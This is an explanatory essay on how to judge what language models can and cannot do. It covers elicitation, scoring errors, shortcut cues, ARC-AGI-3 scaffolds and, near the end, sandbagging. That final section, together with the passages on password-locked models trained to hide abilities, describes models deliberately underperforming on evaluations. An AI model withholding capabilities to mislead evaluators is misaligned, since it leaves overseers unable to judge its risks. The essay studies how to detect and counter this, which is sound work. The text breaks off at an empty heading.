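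Evaluators can check a test's validity by comparing its results with those of other tests. The results should agree with tests of the same ability and differ from tests of other abilities. The test should also resemble the conditions of use, so a model that will sort reviews of romantic comedies should be tested on many of them. Scoring rules can also produce misleading results. Harding and Sharadin mention a coding task on which GPT-4 seemed to get worse between updates, when the model had only changed how it formatted its code and the scoring rule was sensitive to the format.

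### What it means for a model to "try"

Kevin might classify nearly every vase correctly and still lack the ability to identify forgeries. He may remember which vases were fakes from seeing them before, or he may be separating shabby vases from well-kept ones in a set where the forgeries happen to be shabby. To avoid counting such coincidences as capabilities, Harding and Sharadin propose that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it tried. Philosophers have analysed human abilities in similar terms since the early twentieth century.

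A language model may have no intentions, so "trying" needs a definition that doesn't assume any. On Harding and Sharadin's definition, a model tries to do X when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at X. Their full account then runs as follows:

*A model can do X if and only if, under some set of background conditions, this holds reliably across many test questions: when the best explanation of the model's output is that it is directed at X, the model succeeds at X.*

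A good explanation predicts what would have happened if things had been different, so evaluators can test one by changing the conditions. The output should change if they change something that matters to X, and stay the same if they change something that doesn't. In Harding and Sharadin's example, a model answers 57 when someone asks for 23 + 34. The table shows what to expect under three different instructions.

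| Instruction before the question | First answer | If 23 becomes 24 | If "+" becomes "plus" | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57 | 58 | 57 | The model is adding |
| Output 57 whatever the question | 57 | 57 | 57 | The model is repeating a number |
| Output a random number between 50 and 60 | 57, by luck | Any number in the range | Any number in the range | The model is picking at random |

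All three first answers are correct, but only one is evidence that the model can add. A model can also try to add and fail. If its totals were always one too low, it would answer 56, then 57 when 23 became 24, and still 56 when the wording changed. It would count as trying to add because it passed both checks, even though every answer was wrong.

To test a capability, an evaluator asks the model many questions under several sets of background conditions, discards the answers that are not attempts, and looks for conditions in which the model reliably succeeds on the rest. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 questions and gets 57 of the other 60 right. Its raw score is 57%, but it succeeds in 95% of its attempts. Harding and Sharadin warn against relying on the 95% figure when the model attempts only a narrow range of questions.

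Harding and Sharadin's account also separates how likely a model is to try a task from how likely it is to succeed when it tries, which a raw score combines. They argue that training on human feedback mostly makes a model less likely to try harmful tasks, without making it worse at them when it does try. A chain of thought, by contrast, raises the chance that an attempt succeeds.

Harding and Sharadin's account faces difficulties, several of which they acknowledge. In translation, for instance, almost any change to a sentence matters, so there may be no irrelevant change to test. Developers might also train a model so thoroughly that no prompt could get it to attempt hate speech. Perhaps it would still succeed if it tried, but most people would say it had lost the ability. Harding and Sharadin suggest also requiring that the model have some realistic chance of producing the relevant output.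 This seems sensible, but it makes an inability harder to establish, because an evaluator can't try every prompt.

### What counts as the model

Harding and Sharadin's account refers to background conditions, so it needs a boundary between the model and those conditions. They count only the architecture and weights as the language model and treat everything else as background, including the method of splitting text into tokens, the rule for choosing the next token, the wording of the prompt, and any hidden instructions, filters or tools.

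They regard the boundary between a model and the system around it as largely a convention. As a rule of thumb, whatever evaluators keep fixed in every test can count as part of the model, so a complex scaffold that never changes may create a new model. If a perfect filter blocked every harmful answer, the model would keep its general ability to produce such answers, but the combined system would lack it. A regulator might care about the filtered system, but somebody who stole the weights could run them without the filter.

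A claim about capability should also specify the range of cases it covers. If Kevin has memorised every vase that one auction house handles, he can do the job there, even though he couldn't do it elsewhere. Similarly, a model that has memorised its answers can be reliable in a setting where no new questions come up.

If the boundary is drawn this way, giving two models identical prompts may not be a fair comparison, because the wording might suit one of them better. Harding and Sharadin recommend finding the best conditions for each model, which evaluators call elicitation. The requirement that the model is trying rules out prompts that simply contain the answer.

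### Competence and performance

Kevin might also fail because the room is badly lit, even though he still has the ability. Noam Chomsky drew this distinction for language in 1965, separating competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, the use of that capacity on a particular occasion. In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that comparisons between people and machines should respect the distinction, since the same test can hinder each in different ways.

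Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, restate the distinction between performance and competence without assuming that a machine knows anything. Performance is how closely behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence is the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats performs well without competence, while a well-prepared student who panics performs badly despite having it. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers who study language models look for good performance without competence but rarely for competence hidden by poor performance.

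They call this neglect "auxiliary oversight", the assumption that every failure shows a lack of competence, even when something else may have caused it. One of their examples is a comparison by Yair Lakretz and colleagues, in which people did better than language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in sentences with nested clauses. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, but the models had received none. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

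The required form of an answer can also hide what a model can do. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank asked models which of two sentences was better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". They also compared the probabilities the models gave each sentence without asking the question, which often produced better results. Van Duijn and colleagues make a similar point about false-belief tasks, where a model not trained to follow instructions may not answer in the required format but still give the correct ending a higher probability.

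It isn't always clear whether a skill that a test requires is part of the competence being tested. Some models do well at analogies between strings of letters, but their scores fall when researchers shuffle the alphabet. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell took this as evidence that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which the models do badly without a program to help. But if a defender could call any failed step "auxiliary", no failure could count as evidence that a model lacks a competence. The defender would be assuming the competence in advance, just as axiomatic rejection assumes its absence.

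One way to test such an excuse is to do the disputed step for the model. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) formalises this for models that handle images as well as text:

Cap(X; a) = P(success at X | the evaluator sets X's prerequisites to a)

The evaluator tests the model without help, then with correct answers to the prerequisite steps, then with incorrect ones. If a model solved 40% of the shuffled analogies unaided but 90% when it was given each letter's position, difficulty with counting would explain most of its failures. If the score stayed at 40%, difficulty with counting would not explain them.

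The other bias Millière and Rathkopf describe is "mechanistic chauvinism", which means dismissing a model's success because the model didn't achieve it the way a human would. If a network has learned a general method of addition, it can add, even if no person adds like that. The method has to work widely, so a memorised list of sums would not count. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) points out a related double standard, in which researchers excuse people's grammatical mistakes as slips of performance but count a model's mistakes against its competence.

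### Right answers from accidental cues

An AI system can score well on a test of a capability without having that capability. A well-known example is BERT, which scored highly on standard tests of natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one statement follows from another. Harding and Sharadin recount how Tom McCoy and colleagues showed in 2019 that three simple rules of thumb could largely explain the score. One was to accept a conclusion if it shared enough words with the premises. This rule usually works on ordinary test items because conclusions that follow from the premises tend to repeat their words. But the rule also implies that "the lawyer thanked the judge" follows from "the lawyer was thanked by the judge", which contains all the same words. BERT did worse on items that the researchers wrote so that the rules gave the wrong answer.

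This differs from contamination, because BERT did not need to have seen the items before. New questions written in the same style would not have exposed the problem. To find it, the researchers needed a theory of how else BERT could get the right answers, and items on which that method and real inference would lead to different answers.

Even a near-perfect score may require almost no ability. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A move is legal if the column has room. On a board with 1,000 rows, a program that picks a column at random, without looking at the board, makes legal moves in more than 99% of positions. Counting legal moves therefore can't show whether a program keeps track of the board.

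### Routes without a map

Vafa and colleagues applied this lesson to a more realistic task. They trained transformers on directions through a Manhattan street network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example gave a start, a destination and a list of turns, but no map. Some models were trained on shortest routes, some on slightly altered shortest routes, and some on random walks.

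The models did very well by ordinary measures. Between 96% and 99% of their routes were valid, and the model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest one 97% of the time. But a model that correctly tracks its location should allow the same continuations after two different routes to the same corner, if the destination is also the same. On a measure of this, where the true map scores 1, the random-walk model scored 0.50 and the other two scored 0.10 and 0.05.

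The researchers then reconstructed the street map implied by the random-walk model's directions. The map included streets that ran in impossible directions and others that would have needed flyovers. To check whether occasional errors could have caused this, they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, and the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

The researchers also forced the models to take detours. At each turn, they had a fixed chance of replacing the model's choice with the legal turn it ranked lowest. The table gives the share of journeys that remained valid.

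| Training data | No detours | 1% chance per turn | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99% | 66% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Altered shortest routes | 96% | 64% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 51% |

Someone who saw only the first column would think the three models were about equally good at navigation. But the two models trained on shortest routes could plan a journey and couldn't recover when forced off the route, so the claim that they can navigate Manhattan holds only for journeys without detours.

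### Orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked a similar question about physics. Johannes Kepler described the shapes of planetary orbits, and Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of force:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. The researchers trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

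They then trained the model further to predict the force on a planet, and searched for the formula that best matched its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The same procedure recovered the correct law from a comparison model that was given the true masses, positions and velocities, so the procedure was capable of finding it.

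The transformer could still predict orbits, just as Kepler could without a theory of gravity. The result counts against inferring that a model which predicts orbits so well must have learned the law behind them and could use it on related problems. Similarly, models trained on the board game Othello often made mistakes when asked to reconstruct the board, but they had kept enough information about it to identify the legal next moves, which was all their training task required.

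In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the first team had presented the positions, so it would also be a mistake to conclude that transformers can't learn Newton's law. The first team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token. The model therefore started with no information about which bins were close together, and it never learned their arrangement accurately enough to work out distances.

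Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. A transformer that could look back over a long stretch of the orbit then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. When they restricted it to the most recent positions, it came to represent forces. Newton's theory needs only two earlier positions, because over a short interval Δt the next one is approximately:

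r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − GM · r(t)/|r(t)|³ · Δt²

In this formula, r(t) is the planet's position relative to the sun, and M is the sun's mass. The experiment refutes the general claim that transformers can't find this law, though the researchers helped by building in the assumption that only the recent past matters. It doesn't show that a transformer would find the law without such help.

### What looking inside a model adds

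Researchers can sometimes decide between explanations that fit the same behaviour by studying a model's internal activity. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the Manhattan model trained on random walks and found a highly accurate map inside it. For 99.6% of intersections, when the taxi was there, they could tell from the internal activity at least 90% of the time. They also found evidence that the model represented most of the streets between intersections.

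To check that the model used this map, they edited its activity to represent the taxi at a different corner, one move from the destination. The model then chose the right move from the new corner in 93% of cases, compared with 8% when they inserted random corners and 0% without an edit.

Most of the model's mistakes came from failing to track which intersection it had reached. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns, and the signal for the current one weakens when a journey is already long but the destination is still far away, a situation that was very rare in training. When the researchers strengthened the correct signal, the success rate on journeys with detours rose from 63% to 72%.

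Beckmann and colleagues looked at 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same corner, including 94 pairs that had failed Vafa and colleagues' test of matching continuations. In every pair, the random-walk model represented the correct corner for both routes. The test had therefore measured the difficulty of the journeys as well as the quality of the map, a problem of construct validity that undercuts Vafa and colleagues' reading of it. But this criticism applies only to the random-walk model. In the models trained on shortest and altered shortest routes, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% and 17% of intersections, so the internal evidence supports the original conclusion for those two models.

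The random-walk model has a good map but still gets lost, so it isn't a reliable navigator. Because it already has the map, a small improvement in keeping track of its position could make it much more capable, whereas a model with no map would have far more to learn.

Internal evidence can also show that a wrong answer doesn't come from ignorance. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a test in which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly. When researchers added a sentence suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, it got only 48.1% right, about chance. Suppressing a single internal feature connected with refusal brought the score back to 93%. Researchers have also tried to detect deliberate underperformance from internal activity.

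These methods are better at finding an ability than at ruling one out. Even a positive finding needs care. Millière and Rathkopf note that researchers can sometimes read information from a network that makes little use of it. Edits like the one to the taxi's position are useful because they test whether the network uses the information. A negative finding is harder to interpret, since the information may be present in a form that nobody looked for. Researchers studying Othello models, for instance, got different results depending on whether they looked for black and white pieces or for the current player's and the opponent's pieces.

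Certifying that a model lacks an ability would require a nearly complete account of what its network computes, and no such account exists for any large model. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks. Over the past year the team has moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within about 18 months, partly because researchers increasingly need interpretability tools to understand and catch unwanted behaviour in current models. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so outputs alone may reveal less than they used to.

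Behaviour has to be interpreted partly because a network's weights don't read like the lines of a program. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) study a single-layer transformer and explain that networks pack many functions into the same weights, so strong connections can appear between parts that never work together in practice. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, they find that people can describe individual neurons concisely and predict when they will be active. But describing each neuron is not the same as listing everything the neurons can do together, including on prompts nobody has tried.

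## What a failed test shows

Because nobody can yet certify an inability from a model's weights, most claims that a model can't do something rest on a test it failed. How much a failure shows depends on how likely the test was to reveal the ability if the model had it. Call this probability d, and let C be the hypothesis that the model has the ability. If a model without the ability always fails, then after a failure F:

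P(C | F) = P(C)(1 − d) / [P(C)(1 − d) + 1 − P(C)]

Suppose an evaluator starts by giving C a probability of 0.5. A failed test lowers that to 0.41 if the test would have revealed the ability only 30% of the time, and to 0.05 if it would have revealed it 95% of the time. With a higher starting probability, the same failure leaves more room for the ability. An evaluator who was 90% sure that the model had it, perhaps because similar models do, should still give C a probability of 0.31 after the model fails the better test.

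The hard part is finding d. Measuring how often a test misses an ability requires models known to have it, but evaluators usually learn what a model can do from similar tests.

### How many tries

Models choose their words partly at random, so a model may fail a task once and succeed the next time. If it succeeds with probability p on each independent try, its chance of at least one success in n tries is:

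1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model with a success rate of 1% has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 tries, and about a 95% chance in 300. An evaluator who stops after 10 tries will therefore usually see only failures.

If a model fails n times in a row, the 95% upper limit on its success rate p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The rule comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for p. The approximation is slightly too high for small n, so the table gives exact values.

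| Failures in a row | 95% upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 128 | 2.3% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses 128 tries and treats a model as incapable of solving a problem if its success rate is below 2.3%. This is a reasonable convention for studying how training changes a model, but the threshold is too high for ruling out a dangerous ability. If a model succeeded 2% of the time, an attacker who could tell whether a break-in had worked would need only about 50 tries on average. The same success rate would be useless to someone seeking medical advice who couldn't tell which of the 50 answers was right.

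Long tasks make this problem worse. Wang and colleagues give the example of a task with five steps, each of which a model gets right 30% of the time. It completes the whole task 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, of the time, so 128 attempts would all fail about 73% of the time. But a user who could check each step and repeat it until it was right would need, on average, about 17 single-step attempts to finish the task.

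The rule of three also assumes that the conditions stay the same. Three hundred failures with a badly worded prompt are evidence that the model rarely succeeds with that prompt, but they don't establish how often it would succeed with a better one.

### Getting the best out of a model

Evaluators therefore use elicitation to look for conditions in which a model performs better. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed the techniques of the time and estimated how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement. Most techniques matched a more than fivefold increase in training compute, and some matched a more than 20-fold increase. Fine-tuning, or training a finished model a little further, typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. They ran no experiments of their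 own, and developers now build some of these techniques into their models. But the estimates show how badly an evaluator could underestimate a model by only typing in a question and reading the answer.

The easiest method is to change the prompt, for example by adding instructions or a few worked examples. Evaluators can also use prefilling, where they write the opening words of the model's answer and let the model continue. Prefilling partially restores abilities that researchers have deliberately hidden in a model, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026).

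Taking more samples also often helps. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, gave the open model Qwen3.8-27B four attempts at each of 116 difficult physics questions. It got 39% of the questions right on an average attempt, but 60% right at least once. The higher figure is relevant if the user can recognise a correct answer, for example by checking whether a program runs.

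A model may also do better if it reasons for longer. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results on a benchmark of puzzle games without instructions. In a basic set-up, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at "low" reasoning effort, 38.6% at "medium" and 62.7% at the maximum. More reasoning didn't always help, since the model scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off, about twice its score at "low".

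Tools and scaffolds can add more than extra reasoning, especially on long tasks. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a scaffold built around an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, for a competition version of the same games. The agent tried short batches of moves and saved the rules it had confirmed or ruled out in files it could consult later. It scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard while running on a single graphics card with no internet access. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices rather than any one component. An evaluator who adds one improvement to a scaffold and sees little gain therefore can't assume the model has reached its limit.

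Fine-tuning is usually the strongest method, because it changes the model's weights. Further training can also repair a fault that has little to do with the ability in question. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (Li, Yuan and Xu, 2026) describes a model whose score on BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, fell by 47% to 25.14 after extra training. The model often gave the right answer and then kept writing, because a bug had removed the training signal for ending an answer, but the lower score looked like a loss of reasoning ability. Once the engineers fixed the bug, the same training data produced a score of 66.44, higher than before the fall.

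### Models with a hidden ability

Researchers can estimate how often elicitation misses an ability by training models to hide one. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained models to imitate a strong model's answers when the prompt contained a password, and a weak model's answers otherwise. Most of the training examples with weak answers contained a wrong password, so the model had to learn the exact password.

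The researchers then tried to recover the ability without the password. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough, and training on one locked skill could also restore others. Reinforcement learning often worked too, but less reliably, probably in part because there is nothing to reward if the locked model never gives a good answer.

Such experiments can measure d. If an evaluator's full procedure recovers the ability in 19 of 20 locked models, d is about 0.95 for locks of that kind. Other kinds may be harder to open. Hofstätter and colleagues (*The Elicitation Game*, 2025) added circuit breaking, so that the model's internal processing also changed when the password was missing. Prompting still recovered the ability on multiple-choice questions, but on a programming task only fine-tuning did. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that password-locked models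 may be easier to elicit than models that underperform because of their own goals or reasoning. The d measured on locked models may therefore be too high for models that underperform deliberately.

In ordinary evaluations, nobody knows whether the model has a hidden ability. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, recommended in its 2024 elicitation guidelines that evaluators study a model's failures and identify the "spurious" ones. These include refusals and badly formatted tool calls, which a developer or user could probably fix with modest effort. If most failures are spurious, the score is weak evidence of what the model could do once they were fixed.

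### Does training reveal an ability or teach it?

If a model fails a test and passes it after fine-tuning, the evaluator may have taught it the skill. This isn't a serious worry with a password-locked model, because the researchers know the ability was already there. With other models this is often unclear, and researchers disagree about what further training does. Most of the debate concerns reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics.

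Some evidence suggests that this training mostly reveals what a model could already do. Wang and colleagues discuss results by Yang Yue and colleagues, whose trained models solved more problems than the original models on the first attempt, but fewer when both had many attempts. The training seems to have made some good answers more common without adding new ones. Theory also gives a reason to expect this, since a model earns no reward for a solution it never produces.

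Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) improved models without training them. They recorded the internal activity of a small model before and after its developers had trained it to reason, and calculated the average difference. They adapted this difference to a larger, less trained model and added it to that model's activity as it worked. The larger model's score on a mathematics test rose from 61.1% to 71.3%, higher than the 67.8% scored by the version its developers had trained further. The adjustment is the same for every question and seems far too simple to contain much mathematics, so the larger model probably had most of the ability already. The paper calls such abilities "latent", and calls an ability "absent" if a model can acquire it only through training.

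Wang and colleagues argue that training can create new abilities. They invented four systems of algebra, trained models only on single operations, and tested them on chains of two to five. Multiplying the success rates on single steps predicted success on whole chains well. In their example, raising the success rate per step from 30% to 70% raises the success rate on a chain of five from 0.24% to 17%. They count this as a new ability because the original model would almost never have completed the chain. A critic could call the same result an improvement in steps the model could already do, so part of this disagreement is about whether "ability" refers to the steps or to the whole task.

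An evaluator can avoid deciding whether training revealed a skill or taught it by reporting how much training the model needed and what the training data contained. If a few demonstrations restore a broad skill, they probably revealed it, because they contain too little information to teach it. By contrast, O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted even long training on the missing biology. A useful control is to give the same small amount of training to a model known to lack the skill. If that model improves just as much, the training probably taught the skill.

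For a safety decision, the amount of training needed to produce a skill may matter more than whether the training taught the skill or revealed it. If Harding and Sharadin are right that the model is only the architecture and weights, then strictly speaking, fine-tuning produces a different model. But anyone who can download the weights can do the same fine-tuning, so a skill that costs $100 to add is almost as worrying as one that is already there.

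### Apple's puzzles

Researchers at Apple drew a broad conclusion from tests that reasoning models failed, and critics disputed both the tests and the conclusion. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on four kinds of puzzle that they could make gradually harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five discs, 255 for eight and 32,767 for 15.

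The models did well on small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to nearly zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the models also began to write less reasoning, although most were well below their output limits. Giving them an algorithm for solving the puzzle didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches might be running into "fundamental barriers" to general reasoning.

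Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment he credits mostly to the model Claude Opus. He estimated that each move takes about 10 tokens, so the full list for 15 discs would need about 330,000, far above the 64,000 that Apple allowed. Models sometimes stopped early and wrote that they were doing so to keep the answer short. Apple's tests also included a puzzle in which pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat, and the versions with six or more pairs and a boat for three have no solution. Lawsen then asked several models for a short program to print the solution for 15 discs. They nearly always got it right, in under 5,000 tokens, although he says he ran too few trials for a firm result.

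Apple's team revised the paper, removing the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 discs and the river crossings with six or more pairs. They argued that neither change affected the main finding, because the models had started to fail on much smaller puzzles. Accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi began to collapse at seven or eight discs, where the full list of moves fits easily within the limit. Lawsen also acknowledges that accuracy collapsed well before the limit. Most models already failed the river crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

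The revised paper also tests whether long lists fail simply because each move adds another chance of an unlucky random choice. The researchers ran DeepSeek-R1 with the randomness switched off, and its accuracy still collapsed, slightly earlier than before on the Tower of Hanoi. With eight discs, they report, the first mistake typically came around move 40 of 255. Such an early mistake is good evidence that the models hadn't run out of space. It also counts against Lawsen's suggestion that they chose to stop, which could explain an incomplete list but not an illegal move.

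A model that understands the puzzle could still make an early mistake through an occasional slip. If it slips every 40 moves on average, it will complete the 255 moves needed for eight discs only about 0.2% of the time. But it would also fail with five discs more than half the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect at that size. Its slips must have become more frequent as the puzzle grew. In one comparison, it made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 discs but after move 100 with 10. Apple therefore seems to have found a real weakness in how these models carried out long procedures.

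Apple's results support the claim that these models couldn't reliably write out long solutions without a program, but not the claim that the models couldn't solve the Tower of Hanoi, since they could write a program that solves it. Shojaee and colleagues deliberately excluded programs, comparing them to software that does a student's integration in a mathematics exam. Excluding them is fair for studying unaided reasoning, but not for finding out what a system can do when someone gives it a computer.

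The failures also poorly predicted performance on harder kinds of reasoning. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that soon after Apple's critique, reasoning models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In May 2026, an OpenAI model solved a famous open problem in mathematics in a single attempt.

### Right answers marked wrong

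A model can also fail a test because the test is wrong. Physics benchmarks had suggested that the best models still struggled with advanced physics, which didn't match what many physicists saw when they used the models. A Yale-led team, Ansari and colleagues, asked faculty and graduate researchers to re-examine the failures of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on four benchmarks. The reviewers checked all 250 questions on which every attempt in a set of runs had been marked wrong.

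| Benchmark | Questions marked wrong | Faulty question or reference answer | Grading error | Model's own error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| All four | 250 | 143 | 95 | 12 |

Only 12 of the 250 failures, or about 5%, were genuine errors by the model. In the 95 cases of faulty grading, the software rejected a correct answer. In one, the model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6), which is equal to the reference answer, √6P/18.

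The 143 faulty questions are harder to interpret. A result on a question with a missing assumption or a wrong reference answer is not evidence either way, so it would be a mistake to count them all as successes. The auditors repaired some questions in two further benchmarks. One of these questions had asked for the energy of a magnetic system without specifying which of two standard conventions to use, and the two conventions give answers that differ by a factor of four.

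GPT-5.6 Sol's average score on HLE-Physics rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the corrections, but the new score covers only 116 of the original 202 questions. On CritPt, a set of research-level challenges, the published score was 32.3% on 70 questions. The Yale team measured 82.6% on the 56 it had the expertise to check, before changing any wording, and 87.5% on the 54 it kept after repairs. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from how the answers were evaluated. The auditors examined only failures on the four benchmarks in the table, so they would not have noticed wrong answers that the graders had accepted, and the corrected scores may be a little too high.

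The failures that remain are more informative. Ansari and colleagues looked at 45 questions that the model still got wrong at least three times out of four. In one, it found the three numbers it needed, 48, 16 and 128, but added their reciprocals when the question required the sum of the numbers. In another, it overlooked a special case that the question explicitly allowed. In a problem about an exploding projectile, it used a rule about the centre of mass even though the fragments could land at different times. These mistakes suggest that the model had the relevant knowledge of physics but didn't always check what the question required or whether a rule applied.

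The team also gave several open problems in theoretical physics to agents like those that had made progress on open problems in mathematics. The agents fully solved none of them. Open problems have no reference answers that could be wrong, so this result is better evidence of a limit than the old benchmark scores were. Still, it comes from one family of agents and a handful of very hard problems that most human physicists would also fail to solve.

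### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 shows how much a result can depend on what a model is allowed to remember. The organisation ARC Prize launched it in March 2026 to test whether agents can learn in unfamiliar surroundings. The agent sees a simple two-dimensional game and has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. The score compares how many actions the agent takes with how many a typical person takes. Humans can solve all the games, while the best models at launch scored under 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for two leading models that spring.

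In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed part of these poor results to the standard scaffold. After every action, the scaffold deleted the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again each time from only brief notes. Once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters, the scaffold also deleted the oldest moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the older history instead of deleting it, as its products do. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

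ARC Prize later began reporting both kinds of result. The table also includes ARC Prize's standard score for GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

| Model | Standard set-up | Set-up that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
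| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Critics discounted the higher scores because of the gap. The Next Web expressed this view in the title of its article, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, stresses that GPT-6.2 Astra needed a special set-up to reach 100%. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize defended the standard set-up as fair because it gives every developer's model the same interface. ARC Prize also thinks a truly general AI should be able to solve the games with the standard set-up.

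That is a good reason to use the standard set-up for comparing models, but not for deciding what a model can't do. The adapted set-up supplies no rules, hints or game-playing software. It only lets the model keep what it has already worked out, so the model still does all the learning. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move would probably play badly too, and nobody would conclude that they couldn't learn games. The case is different when an agent can also run code. In another ARC Prize test, GPT-6 Astra wrote a maze solver and a program to predict patrols' movements, and ARC Prize treats that result as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

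The set-up doesn't explain all of the improvement since the spring. Scores on the standard version alone rose from under 1% to 70.3% in about eight months, so the models themselves became much better at these games. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing more actions than people even when they solved a game, but with its reasoning kept, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels.

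Better memory also made the effort setting matter much less. GPT-6 Astra's scores varied widely with effort in the standard set-up, but stayed between 96.7% and 99.9% when its reasoning was kept. An evaluator who tested only the standard set-up at low effort would have reported that the model failed most of the benchmark. Maximum effort would have recovered about half of the missing score, but recovering nearly all of it would have required changing the scaffold.

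Some models still score close to zero on ARC Prize's October 2026 list of results, where DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.81% and Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 0.42%. These scores may reflect real limits. But Frieder's agent used an open model and did far better on the competition's games, so a low score on the list is weak evidence about what the model could do after weeks of work on its scaffold and training.

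## Systems that may hide what they can do

Better prompts, tools and scaffolds help when a model fails by accident, but a model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Evaluators ordinarily assume that the system is trying to succeed. If it might not be, a failure is weaker evidence that it lacks the capability, however often they repeat the test.

Let C again be the hypothesis that the model has the ability, and let s be the probability that a model with the ability would withhold it throughout the test. A model that tries will succeed sooner or later if the evaluator runs enough attempts under good conditions, while a model that withholds the ability will fail every time. After a very long run of failures F, therefore:

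P(C | F) ≈ s · P(C) / [s · P(C) + 1 − P(C)]

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula. If the evaluator gave C a probability of 0.5 beforehand and s is 0.1, no number of failures can lower that probability below about 0.09. If the evaluator started at 0.9, the limit is about 0.47. To go lower, the evaluator needs evidence that the model was trying, or a method that brings out the ability even if the model wasn't trying.

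### Error, refusal and deliberate failure

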